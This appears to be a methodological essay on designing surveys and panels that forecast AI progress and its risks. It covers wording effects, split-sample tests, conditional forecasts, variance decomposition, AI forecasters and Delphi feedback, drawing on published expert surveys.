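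Writers choose which milestone's forecast to feature. In 2022, AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* led with the forecast for tasks, 37 years until a 50% chance, and acknowledged that leaving out occupations biased the figure. Of 20 articles Adamczewski examined that cited the 2023 survey, seven gave a date for at least one of the milestones. Six of those gave a date only for tasks, and one gave dates for both.

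The two clusters are the most interesting part of the result for a panel meant to separate views, because they may be the rival camps. An organiser should plot every answer before calculating any average.

### Percentages and odds

The largest known framing effect concerns small probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute asked two groups of college graduates for the risk of human extinction. One group answered with a percentage, and its median was 5%. The other group first read examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Its median was about 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times smaller.

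Grace and colleagues cite this as an extreme sign that forecasts may be inaccurate, though they think researchers' expertise and training in numbers might reduce the effect. In a later defence of the surveys, AI Impacts doubted, for several reasons, that researchers who say 5% really mean something tiny. Someone whose true estimate was 0.0001% but who felt obliged to give a whole number would write 0 or 1. Many researchers gave 10% or more, and it would be odd if those answers were also confused attempts to write tiny numbers. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave slightly higher figures, although they had presumably had more chances to compare AI with other unlikely disasters. AI Impacts also notes that it knows of only one case where the effect has appeared, and that nobody has shown which format is more reliable.

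The Institute's test changed both the examples and the form of the answer, so it can't show which one mattered. A follow-up would need four groups: percentages with and without examples, and odds with and without examples. Different lists of examples are also worth testing, because a list that included the 1-in-6 chance of rolling a particular number on a die might pull answers down less than one containing only rare events.

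Small changes in wording can shift a panel's answers, but they don't always. In 2023, AI Impacts asked one group for the chance that "future AI advances" would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. A second group received the same question about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". Losing control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so the second answer should be no higher than the first. The medians were 5% and 10%, and the means 16.2% and 19.4%. The difference between the means is about 2.7 times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The medians in 2022 were also 5% and 10%. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine, as it did for Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters. By contrast, when the researchers added work on biased AI to a list of examples of AI safety research, answers about how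 much priority such research deserved hardly changed (n = 1,329, p = 0.564).

### When a shift in the answers matters

A framing effect is fatal to some uses of a question and harmless to others. Suppose a designer tries two wordings of question C, and two of question D, on people who hold rival views:

| | Holders of View 1 | Holders of View 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question C, first wording | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
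| Question C, second wording | 40% | 20% | 20 points |
| Question D, first wording | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| Question D, second wording | 40% | 40% | 0 points |

On question C, the wording moves everyone by 30 points, so a policymaker learns little from the panel about how likely the event is. But the gap between the camps remains, so a yes favours View 1 and a no favours View 2 under either wording. The strength of the evidence changes somewhat, since a yes is 1.4 times as probable under View 1 as under View 2 with the first wording, and twice as probable with the second. The expected information is nearly the same, at 0.030 bits with the first wording and 0.035 bits with the second.

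On question D, the gap exists only under the first wording, so a yes would be evidence for View 1 with that wording and no evidence with the second. Nobody should use the question to compare the views until the designer finds out why the answers differ and writes a version that passes a new test.

Gaps in percentage points are misleading near 0% and 100%. Suppose two camps give an event probabilities of 5% and 1% when they answer in percentages, and the equivalent of 0.05% and 0.01% when they answer in odds. The event is five times as probable under the first view in both formats, but the expected information from the outcome falls from 0.011 bits to 0.0001 bits. For rare events, the designer should compare the likelihood ratios and the expected information as well as the gaps.

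The 2023 survey contains something close to question D. Grace and colleagues compared respondents by the region where they had studied as undergraduates. When asked directly about AI causing extinction or a similar loss of power, respondents who had studied in Asia gave a median of 10%, and those who had studied in Europe or North America gave a median of 5%. Another question asked respondents to assume that machines could do every task and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The median for the worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", was 5% in every region. People who had thought a lot about the subject also gave a higher median on the direct question than people who had thought little (9% and 5%), but both groups gave a median of 5% on the other question.

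The two questions differ somewhat in content, so this isn't a pure framing effect. The medians may also be equal despite a real difference, because many people favour round numbers and answer 5. Comparing means or whole distributions would help. Still, an organiser who had asked only about the five outcomes could easily have concluded that these groups did not disagree.

### Running a split-sample test

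A split-sample test gives different wordings of one question to randomly chosen halves of a panel. To find out whether the wording changes the gap between two camps, a designer can proceed as follows:

1. Write two versions that differ in one respect, and ask a holder of each view to confirm that they mean the same thing.
2. Ask a few people to answer each version while thinking aloud. AI Impacts does this before its surveys, and it is the cheapest way to catch a misreading.
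3. Sort the panel into camps using something other than the question under test, such as answers to an earlier survey.
4. Within each camp, assign half the people at random to each version.
5. Before seeing any answers, write down which result would lead to keeping the question, rewriting it or dropping it.
6. Calculate the gap between the camps under each version, then the difference between the two gaps and its margin of error.

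Sorting people into camps by their answers to the question itself would guarantee a gap between the camps, since the high answers would all be in one. Randomising within each camp prevents most holders of one view from getting the same version of the question.

Randomising the wording within one survey is a better test of its effect than comparing two separate surveys. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the answers of an audience at Harvard to a question adapted from the 2023 AI Impacts survey. The audience's median was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among the researchers in the 2023 survey. But the audience had chosen to attend an event about the risk, the question had an extra phrase in brackets, people picked a range instead of writing a number, and more than two years had passed, so no analysis could separate the effects of these differences.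 The 2019 survey of AI researchers is similarly hard to compare with others. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the team that ran the 2019 survey reworded many of the 2016 questions, including the definition of human-level AI. The 2019 median for an extremely bad outcome was 2%, against 5% in 2016 and 2022, and the cause could be the wording, the people or the year.

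#### How many people the test needs

The number depends on how widely answers vary within a camp, which the standard deviation measures. On AI Impacts' three extinction questions in 2023, it was between 22 and 26 points across all respondents, so 25 is a reasonable figure for planning. To compare two groups, the usual formula is:

people in each group = 2 × 7.84 × (standard deviation / difference to detect)²

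The 7.84 comes from the conventional 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no real difference and 80% chance of detecting a difference that exists. For a 20-point gap between two camps, the formula gives 2 × 7.84 × (25/20)² = 24.5, which rounds up to 25 people per camp.

Finding out whether the wording changes the gap is harder, because it involves four averages (two camps, each with two wordings), and each has its own error. The 2 in the formula becomes a 4, and the number of groups doubles too:

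| To detect | Groups | People in each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 20-point gap between camps | 2 | 25 | 50 |
| A 20-point change in the gap between wordings | 4 | 49 | 196 |
| A 10-point change in the gap between wordings | 4 | 196 | 784 |

Questions on which answers vary more widely need more people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that when LEAP asked how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040, a quarter of the experts said 81% or more and another quarter said 30% or less. That spread suggests a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points, which would raise the number of people needed from 49 to 71. Answers within a single camp should vary less than those of the whole panel, which would lower the number again.

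A panel with LEAP's 339 experts could therefore detect a gap that disappears, but not one that shrinks by half. Changes are harder to detect when the camps are uneven. If only 15% of the experts held one of the views, about 25 of that group would see each wording, and the smallest change the test could reliably detect would be about 21 points.

Failing to detect a change doesn't show that the gap is stable. With 49 people in each group, the margin of error on the change is about 14 points. If the gap is 20 points under one wording and 15 under the other, the true change could be anywhere from a 19-point fall to a 9-point rise. The designer should also look at each gap separately. Each has a margin of about 10 points, so both gaps are clearly above zero, and the question has passed a modest test.

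The test needs far fewer people if each person answers both wordings, a few weeks apart, because each person serves as their own comparison. If answers to the two versions have a correlation of 0.6, it needs about 20 people in each camp, or 40 altogether instead of 196. But some people will remember their first answer and repeat it, which hides the effect of the wording. Randomising the order doesn't prevent this, but if the effect is much smaller in the second answers than in the first, people are probably remembering their first answers.

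Members of the public, whom LEAP also surveys, are easier to recruit than experts and are useful for finding confusing questions. But a wording that causes them no trouble may still mislead experts, who bring their own technical meanings to words such as "automate". A wording that sways the public may also have less effect on experts. In Fox and Clemen's experiments, the number of options had less effect on people who knew the subject.

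Testing many wordings and keeping the one with the widest gap can also make the camps appear to disagree when they don't. If they agree, each test still has a 5% chance of showing a significant gap, so ten independent tests have about a 40% chance of showing at least one. The chosen wording needs a second test with new people.

### If no wording is neutral

A critic might say that every wording favours somebody, so testing can only replace one bias with another. This is a serious problem for an organiser who wants to report what experts believe. Adamczewski concedes that purists could call expert opinion on these questions undefined or unstable, but argues that useful results require combining the versions anyway.

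Comparing views is less demanding, because the question only has to separate the camps whichever reasonable wording the organiser picks. The organiser can test this by letting each side write the version it considers fair. Someone on the *AI 2027* side might ask about tasks, and someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor might ask about occupations. If the first camp gives the higher probability on both versions, neither side can blame the wording for the disagreement. The organiser should report both results rather than average them, because averaging would give question D a gap of 10 points, which neither wording showed.

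Another approach is to show respondents the conflict in their own answers. A respondent might say the milestone has an even chance of being reached within 20 years, then answer 30% when a second question asks for its probability within 20 years. The survey would show both figures and ask which one to change, much as the Forecasting Research Institute's software does for conditional probabilities. This produces one considered answer per person, though some people will change whichever number is easier to edit.

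Nobody knows which format is more accurate. Grace and colleagues say they don't know whether fixed years or fixed probabilities give better forecasts, and they weight the two equally. The same uncertainty applies to percentages and odds.

For dates, AI Impacts' data could eventually show which question format produces more accurate forecasts. Its 2023 survey asked about 39 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or building a website that handles payments, with about 250 respondents per task, half in each format. Researchers could score both formats as these tasks become feasible. Before 2033 the comparison would depend partly on the fitted curves, because 2033 is the earliest date in the fixed-years format. Judges would also have to decide when a task had become "feasible", which the survey takes to mean that a leading laboratory could do it within a year if it chose to.

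The fixed-probabilities format would probably do best in such a comparison today, since it gives earlier dates and progress has been faster than most people expected. That would be weak evidence that it is better in general, because the 39 tasks all depend on the same run of progress, and any format that produced early dates would have done well. A fair comparison needs forecasts from several periods, including some in which AI progressed more slowly than people expected.

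## Asking conditional questions

Carla thinks rapid AI progress is 60% likely and expects the economy to grow by 3% a year if it comes. Dan thinks it is 10% likely and expects 8%. Both expect 2% growth otherwise. Their overall expectations are identical:

Carla: 0.6 × 3% + 0.4 × 2% = 2.6%

Dan: 0.1 × 8% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.6%

If the organiser asked only about growth, Carla and Dan would seem to agree, because their disagreements about the pace of AI and its effects happen to cancel out. To find these disagreements, the organiser has to ask for conditional forecasts, which are forecasts of one thing on the assumption that another has happened. Each of them would be asked how likely rapid progress is, and how much growth they expect with and without it.

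### Growth and work in the rapid scenario

Karger and colleagues asked conditional questions in their survey on AI and the economy, using LEAP's slow, moderate and rapid scenarios. They surveyed 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. Participants, who spent eight hours on average, forecast the American economy for 2030 and 2050, first taking everything into account and then assuming each scenario in turn.

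The table gives median forecasts of annual growth, averaged over five years, and of the labour force participation rate, which is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. That rate was 62.6% in January 2025. "AI experts" combines the company and policy groups.

| | Growth, 2025–29 | The same, if rapid | Growth, 2045–49 | The same, if rapid | Participation, 2050 | The same, if rapid |
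|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

Without a scenario to assume, every group gives almost the same forecast for the late 2020s. The groups differ more when asked to assume rapid progress, most clearly for the late 2040s, when the gap between economists and AI experts grows from 0.5 percentage points to 1.8. Members of the same group disagree even more than the groups do. If progress was rapid, a quarter of the AI experts expected growth of 10% or more in the late 2040s, and another quarter expected about 3% or less.

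The economists' answers can look contradictory. On average they gave moderate or rapid progress a 61% chance, yet their median forecast for the late 2020s was only slightly above the 2.4% growth of the previous five years. But their median forecasts for the three scenarios were 2.0%, 2.6% and 3.3%, and weighting those by the average probabilities gives:

0.386 × 2.0% + 0.474 × 2.6% + 0.140 × 3.3% ≈ 2.5%

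The economists expect AI to improve a lot but to change growth only a little by 2030. The reason they gave most often was slow and uneven adoption, as happened with electricity and personal computers. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

### Separating disagreement about pace from disagreement about effects

To find out which disagreement matters more, Karger and colleagues split the variance of the forecasts into parts. (Variance is the square of the standard deviation.) Their appendix explains the method with two invented forecasters of growth in 2030:

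| Forecaster | Scenario | Probability | Expected growth | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rapid | 40% | 8.0% | 0.9 |
| A | Slow or moderate | 60% | 2.0% | 0.6 |
| B | Rapid | 10% | 6.0% | 0.9 |
| B | Slow or moderate | 90% | 2.4% | 0.6 |

Imagine picking a forecaster at random, then picking a scenario using that forecaster's probabilities, then drawing a growth figure from that forecaster's range for that scenario. The variance of the figures drawn this way has four parts:

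1. **Uncertainty within a scenario.** Even someone who knew which scenario was coming would be unsure about growth. The average chance of rapid progress is 25%, so this part is 0.25 × 0.9² + 0.75 × 0.6² = 0.47.
2. **Disagreement about effects.** A and B expect different growth in the same scenario. A gives rapid progress four times B's probability, so A supplies 80% of the draws in that scenario, and the variance between them is 0.8 × 0.2 × (8 − 6)² = 0.64. In the other scenario A supplies 40% of the draws, and the variance is 0.4 × 0.6 × (2.4 − 2)² = 0.04. The weighted average is 0.25 × 0.64 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.19.
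3. **Uncertainty about pace.** Average growth is 7.6% in the rapid draws and 2.24% in the others, a gap of 5.36 points. Each forecaster is unsure which scenario will happen. For a probability p that uncertainty is p × (1 − p), which is 0.24 for A and 0.09 for B, or 0.165 on average. Multiplying by the square of the gap gives 0.165 × 5.36² = 4.74.
4. **Disagreement about pace.** A's 40% and B's 10% are each 15 points from the average, so this part is 0.15² × 5.36² = 0.65.

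Disagreement about pace makes up 11% of the total of 6.05 and disagreement about effects 3%, so A and B mostly disagree about pace. For Carla and Dan, the same steps give 0.18 for pace and 1.07 for effects, so they disagree mainly about effects.

The real forecasts needed one more step. Participants had given their 10th and 90th percentiles only for the plain forecast and the rapid scenario, so Karger and colleagues merged the slow and moderate scenarios and worked out what each person's answers implied for the two together. The results were:

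| | Uncertainty within a scenario | Disagreement about effects | Uncertainty about pace | Disagreement about pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists: growth, 2030 | 78.7% | 16.1% | 4.9% | 0.3% |
| Economists: growth, 2050 | 75.3% | 19.4% | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| Economists: participation, 2030 | 85.2% | 11.6% | 3.0% | 0.2% |
| Economists: participation, 2050 | 56.7% | 39.7% | 3.5% | 0.2% |
| AI experts: participation, 2050 | 34.0% | 61.7% | 3.6% | 0.7% |

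In every row but the last, most of the variance comes from individual forecasters being unsure. The exception is participation in 2050, where the AI experts' disagreement about effects outweighed their uncertainty. Nearly all of the variance from disagreement concerns effects. Superforecasters and the public show the same pattern.

### Whether the dispute is about AI or about economics

The economist Tom Cunningham had reached the opposite conclusion a few months earlier. His *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) tabulated published estimates of the extra growth AI would bring, such as 1.5 percentage points a year from Goldman Sachs. Karger and colleagues quote him as saying, "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." In his view, forecasters disagree much more about how capable AI will become than about how fast firms will adopt it or how well it can replace human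 services.

AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* contrasts two economists. Daron Acemoglu projects that AI will raise American productivity by 0.71% over ten years, while scenarios by Anton Korinek reach growth of 18% a year. But Acemoglu's estimate is about the AI that firms could realistically adopt soon, and Korinek's figure is for an economy that already has artificial general intelligence, so each could accept the other's arithmetic. We can't tell from the published numbers whether they would still disagree about the same AI, which is why Karger and colleagues asked everyone to assume the same scenarios.

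In a working paper described by ProMarket, Benjamin Verschuere and Angus Cameron say forecasts also differ partly because economists estimate growth, jobs and prices separately, and partly because models focus on what AI can do now instead of how fast it will spread and how much of each job it will reach.

It is harder to judge how far the finding of Karger and colleagues depends on their scenarios. They worry most that each scenario covers research, software, creative work and robots at once. Two economists could both assume "rapid" progress while one imagined excellent software with clumsy robots and the other imagined both working perfectly. The rapid scenario also has no upper limit, so one economist may have pictured AI that only just qualified and another may have pictured far more capable AI. The calculation would count the resulting difference in growth forecasts as a disagreement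 about AI's effects, although it comes from different assumptions about AI's capabilities.

For Cunningham to be right about growth in 2030, about half of the 16.1% would have to come from such differences. Karger and colleagues doubt the effect is that large, because participants who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics. Merging the slow and moderate scenarios also hides some disagreement about pace, but probably not much, because the economists' median forecasts for the two differ by only 0.6 points. Even if their splits of probability between the two had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, this would explain only about 1% of the variance.

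A better reason for caution is the small gap in expected growth between scenarios. The calculation multiplies disagreement about pace by the square of that gap, and the economists expected growth only about one point higher with rapid progress than without it. Even if 14% of them had been certain of rapid progress and the other 86% certain that it would not come, pace would have explained only about 5% of the variance. The economists do disagree about pace, since a quarter of them gave the slow scenario 17% or less and another quarter gave it 60% or more. The share is small because they expect AI to have modest effects, so this disagreement hardly affects their growth forecasts.

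On a panel that included people who expect explosive growth, the average gap might be five points instead of one, and the same disagreement about pace would count 25 times as much. Cunningham's conclusion could therefore hold for the public debate while the opposite holds for the economists in the survey. Karger and colleagues accept that their sample may have missed the most extreme views. They also dropped anyone whose plain forecast was too narrow to be consistent with their forecast under rapid progress. For growth in 2030, this removed 22% of AI experts and 38% of the public. They were probably more likely than others to expect large effects from rapid progress, so removing them would have lowered the share for pace.

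The 2050 results are weaker evidence because the scenarios describe AI in 2030 but not in the twenty years after. Two experts who agree about 2030 may expect very different AI in 2045, and the calculation counts that difference as disagreement about AI's effects. This could explain part of the rise in the economists' figure for labour force participation, from 11.6% to 39.7%.

A panel could test how much the wording matters by giving a random half of its members the composite scenario and the rest narrower conditions, such as one level of a software ladder. If people who assume the same software ability still expect very different growth, the wording is not the main cause of their disagreement.

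### A condition that closed one gap and left another open

A smaller study had already used conditional questions to find where its participants disagreed. In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters whether AI progress would become three times as fast, meaning that some two-year period before 2029 would see as much growth in "effective compute" as the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute is the computing power used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods, so doubling both counts as a fourfold increase.

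The experts' median probability was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When the organisers asked them to assume that AI had done better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians became 20.5% and 18%. The gap fell from 12 points to 2.5, so the organisers had found an observable event that accounted for most of the difference in this dispute.

They had less success with the consequences. The study also asked about four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The superforecasters gave each a median probability below 0.5%, while the experts gave each more than 18%. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold speed-up raised both groups' answers by similar proportions, so the gap remained. Proportional increases can widen a gap in percentage points, as when doubling 0.5% and 18% gives 1% and 36%.

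The participants' written reasons suggest that they made different assumptions. The experts generally took a threefold speed-up to mean that artificial general intelligence had arrived, while the superforecasters were split on that. Some also doubted that even general intelligence would change energy use so much, because of physical limits and human intervention. A follow-up could separate these two explanations by stating whether general intelligence exists in the assumed world. With eight experts and ten superforecasters, all the medians are fragile, and METR calls the results only suggestive.

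### Checking that the answers add up

A person's plain probability for an event has to be the average of their conditional probabilities, weighted by how likely they think each condition is. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median specialist put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic killing 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models reached certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. If the 0.3% includes the chance that models reach those abilities, someone who gave both answers could put that chance at 20% at most, because 0.2 × 1.5% is already 0.3%. If it is the risk without those abilities, there is no such limit. The organiser should therefore tell respondents which of the two the plain question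 means.

Medians do not follow the weighted-average rule. Dan gives 90% to growth of about 2%, so his median forecast is about 2%, although his average is 2.6%. The plain median must only lie within the range of the conditional medians. If the organiser wants a strict check, it is easier to ask for the probability that growth will exceed a threshold, such as 3%, because probabilities must obey the rule exactly.

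When answers failed their checks, Karger and colleagues invited the participants to revise them. The group results changed little. The organiser should also keep the original answers, to see which numbers people changed.

### Conditional forecasts and causes

A conditional forecast describes what someone expects to see if the condition holds, not what the condition would cause. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, gives the example of asking in 2025 whether the economy would be bad in 2027 if the Democrats won the 2026 election. A bad economy in 2026 could help them win and then continue into 2027, so a "yes" would not be evidence about the effects of their policies.

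The same problem arises with AI. Suppose an investment boom has a 50% chance of happening, and the chance of rapid AI progress is 30% in a boom and 10% without one. Growth is 3% in a boom and 2% without one, whatever happens to AI. Someone who believed this should forecast growth of 2.75% if progress is rapid and 2.44% if it is not, even though they think AI has no effect on growth.

In the survey of economic effects, the first growth forecast covers 2025 to 2029, but the scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, so strong growth could help to pay for the AI progress. Karger and colleagues estimate that there would be around 10 million fewer jobs by 2050 in the rapid scenario than in the slow one. They took the difference between the economists' forecasts of labour force participation in the rapid scenario (55.0%) and the slow scenario (59.2%), and multiplied it by about 270 million adults.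 They describe the result as the effect of moving between scenarios, rather than of AI progress alone, because a world with rapid AI progress would probably differ in other ways too.

Two panellists could give different growth figures for the rapid-progress scenario only because one associates it with an economic boom. This matters when the organiser wants to identify what the dispute is about, but not when comparing track records, because the outcome can favour one conditional forecast over another whatever caused it. Adding to the condition helps. For example, the organiser could ask about growth if AI progress is rapid and business investment outside AI has not grown unusually fast. But each addition makes the condition less likely to be met and the question longer, and ten yes-or-no additions would produce 1,024 combinations.

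### Conditions that never happen

If rapid progress never comes, an expert panel cannot score the forecasts that assumed it. Prediction markets, where people bet on events, refund the bets when a condition is not met, and Alexander gives this inconvenience as one reason they have been slow to offer conditional questions.

Suppose two views give an event probabilities of 70% and 20% if progress is rapid. When progress is rapid, the outcome provides 0.19 bits of evidence on average about which view is right. If both sides think rapid progress has a 14% chance, the expected information is only 0.03 bits. Carla and Dan have a similar problem. If rapid progress doesn't come, growth of 2% favours neither of them. The only evidence is the absence of rapid progress, which Dan gave a 90% chance and Carla 40%, a likelihood ratio of 2.25 in his favour. Dan's most distinctive belief, his forecast of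 8% growth, would go untested.

The designer can choose conditions that both sides think fairly likely, or divide the future into scenarios so that exactly one will apply. The survey of economic effects used scenarios, but its participants gave full ranges only for the rapid one, which every group thought least likely. If the slow or moderate scenario happens, the organisers can score only a median. Scoring also depends on which scenario happened, which a panel will decide by vote.

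### Judging a world one doesn't expect

People may also answer badly when they think the condition is unlikely. They have had less reason to think about it, and a prize for accuracy gives them little reason to start, since their answer will probably never be scored.

The rapid scenario describes AI that outperforms every customer service agent, paralegal and clerical worker. Yet asking economists to assume this scenario made no statistically detectable difference to which occupations they expected to grow or shrink by 2030, although few people rated each occupation. Their median forecast of unemployment in 2030 rose only from 5% to 6%. Perhaps they believed that employers would be slow to use AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor do. Or perhaps they adjusted their usual forecast slightly without working through what the scenario implied. Karger and colleagues suggest that forecasters may also have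 relied too heavily on past data, which the survey displayed prominently.

To look for signs of this, the organiser can ask respondents, before they give a number, to write a few sentences on how the condition came about and what else would be true in that world. Someone who expects little change because of slow adoption will usually say so. Asking again with a stronger condition, as the METR study did with its tenfold speed-up, also helps. An answer that doesn't change at all needs an explanation. To test the effect of past data, the organiser could show the chart to a random half of the panel.

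### AI systems as conditional forecasters

AI systems are attractive for conditional questions because they can answer hundreds of combinations. Alexander reports that they now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. But when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions around late 2025, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones, apparently because they did not fully understand what a condition was. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement. In November 2026 they still thought the systems were worse than top superforecasters on conditional questions, and would not guess whether the systems were better or worse than an average smart person. The Institute expected better measurements within a few months.

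The Institute is using Freeciv, a free strategy game about building civilisations, to measure how well AI systems handle cause and effect. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on many times, then compare an AI's forecast with the actual spread of results. They can't do this with the real economy, and it is unclear how well skill at forecasting the game carries over to it.

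The Forecasting Research Institute already publishes conditional forecasts by AI. Its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes weekly risk forecasts by leading models, each of which searches the web and gives its reasons. Four models took part at the launch in September 2026. Each model forecasts the top score that any AI will have six months later on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability, and then forecasts catastrophes assuming that the score turns out higher or lower than expected.

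*Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the models' median forecast for the score on March 10, 2027 was 176. When each model assumed a score at its own 75th percentile, its probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 typically rose by a factor of 1.42. Applying that factor to the group's unconditional forecast of 0.47% gives about 0.67%. Because each model assumed a different score, the organiser can't compare their conditional answers directly. Asking every model about the same score, such as 185, would fix this.

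The catastrophe question won't produce a useful accuracy score for years, but the condition will resolve in March 2027. If the resulting score is near the models' 75th percentiles, the Institute can ask the same four models for their risk forecasts again and see whether they have risen by a factor of about 1.42. Other news from those six months could also change the answers, so the fairest test would give the models only the September information and the new score.

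## Collecting answers without pressing the panel into agreement

The organiser has to decide whether panel members should see one another's answers. The best-known method of sharing them is Delphi, a survey in several rounds in which experts see a summary of the group's anonymous answers and may revise their own. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, which advised the US Air Force, developed it in the 1950s. Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, described an early exercise in which seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs a Soviet planner would need to cut American arms production by a given amount. Their stated aim was the group's "most reliable opinion consensus". A consensus suits a commander who needs one number, but an organiser comparing rival views needs the disagreement that Delphi tends to remove.

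The classic version has four questionnaires, as Helmer-Hirschberg (1967), in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, explained:

1. Each expert answers privately.
2. The organiser sends everyone the median and the interquartile range, which contains the middle half of the answers. Experts may revise, and the organiser invites anyone outside the range to defend their answer or reconsider it.
3. The organiser circulates the reasons, without names, along with the new median and range. Experts revise again, and those still outside the range say why the other side's reasons did not persuade them.
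4. Everyone sees these replies and answers for the last time. The median of the final answers becomes the group's answer.

Dalkey's *Experiments in Group Prediction* (1968) reports that in RAND's experiments, a wide initial spread of answers usually narrowed with each round. *The Delphi Technique* (1986) describes a later six-round test in which groups settled after the fourth round.

### Moving toward the truth or toward each other

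Answers can converge because panelists have learned something that brings them closer to the truth, or because they have copied one another. Either can narrow the spread of answers and improve panelists' scores, so neither change shows which happened.

Suppose half a panel gives an event a 10% chance and the other half gives it 70%. The organiser reports the median, 40%, which no panellist gave. The table shows what happens if everyone then moves halfway to 40%, or all the way, without learning anything about the event.

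| | No revision | Halfway | All the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two forecasts | 10% and 70% | 25% and 55% | 40% and 40% |
| Members' average Brier score if the event happens | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Members' average Brier score if it does not | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Brier score of the group's average forecast (happens / does not) | 0.36 / 0.16 | 0.36 / 0.16 | 0.36 / 0.16 |
| Expected information about which half forecasts better | 0.30 bits | 0.07 bits | 0 bits |

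The members' scores improve whatever happens, but the group's average forecast is exactly as good as before. This follows from an identity known as the diversity prediction theorem, in which every error is squared:

error of the group's average = average error of the members − variance of the members' answers

If the variance of the panel's answers falls while the group's average stays the same, the members' average squared error falls by the same amount. Better individual scores after a round of feedback therefore don't prove that anyone learned anything. The organiser has to check whether the group's average moved closer to the truth.

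If panelists move halfway toward agreement, about three quarters of the information is lost, because the information is roughly proportional to the square of the gap between their answers. Even mild pressure to agree therefore seriously weakens a panel meant to compare views.

The median is unstable when a panel has two camps. If one camp in a panel of 20 answers 10% and the other answers 70%, the median is 10% when eleven people are in the low camp and 70% when nine are, so two people changing sides can move it by 60 points. When panelists outside the interquartile range must justify their answers in writing, a camp with less than a quarter of the panel has to do this while the majority does not. Revising their answers is the easiest way for its members to avoid the extra work.

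### Experiments with feedback

Linstone and Turoff's collection *The Delphi Method* (1975) includes an experiment with false feedback. M. Scheibe, M. Skutsch and J. Schofer asked a class of 21 transport planners to rate the importance of nine goals for a new transport link on a nine-point scale. After the first round, they replaced the real distribution of answers for one goal (keeping costs down) with an invented one that had a very different average, and gave no reasons for it. In the second round, some participants moved their ratings toward the invented average. By the third, the ratings were again similar to those of the first round, but they stayed slightly lower for the rest of the exercise.

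The experiment shows that people will move toward a number that none of their colleagues gave. It involved only one goal and one class, and it can't show whether feedback harms accuracy, because the importance of a goal has no true value. In a questionnaire afterwards, those who had conformed more to the most common answer tended to be less satisfied and to say they had got less from the feedback. Scheibe and colleagues suspected that anonymity had made it easy to give in "only on paper" and keep the original opinion. If so, an organiser who treated the final round as the panel's real view would be recording something that many members did not believe.

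Another chapter, by Norman Mulgrave and Alex Ducanis, reports a three-round Delphi with 98 graduate students, most of them schoolteachers. The researchers used a personality test to compare the most dogmatic students with the least dogmatic. In the second round, both groups changed more than half of their answers that lay outside the interquartile range and fewer than a third of those inside it. Some of the outlying answers were probably careless mistakes, which the students were right to correct. But the dogmatic students, whom the researchers had expected to hold out, changed their answers more often than the others. Mulgrave and Ducanis suggested that dogmatic people look for an authority and that the median served as one.

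New facts have a better record than feedback about the group's answers alone. Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970), in *The Delphi Method, IV*, gave two groups 20 general-knowledge questions and let them revise their answers after feedback. Adding a relevant fact to the median and quartiles made the revised answers significantly more accurate, and people changed more of them. Telling people where their answers ranked in the group did no better than giving them the median and quartiles alone.

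#### The dispute over social influence

A more recent argument concerns the "wisdom of crowds", the finding that the average of many people's guesses is often closer to the truth than most of the individual guesses. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) tested what happens when guessers can see one another's answers. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006 (198). Each student answered every question five times and earned money for close answers. Between rounds, some groups saw the average of their members' answers, some saw every member's answer, and some saw neither.

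Seeing other answers greatly reduced the spread but did not significantly reduce the group's error, so the true value ended up closer to the edge of the range of answers. Groups that had seen no other answers needed about one fewer person on each side of the middle, out of a possible six, to enclose the true value. Students who had seen other answers also became more confident than those who had not, although their groups were no more accurate.

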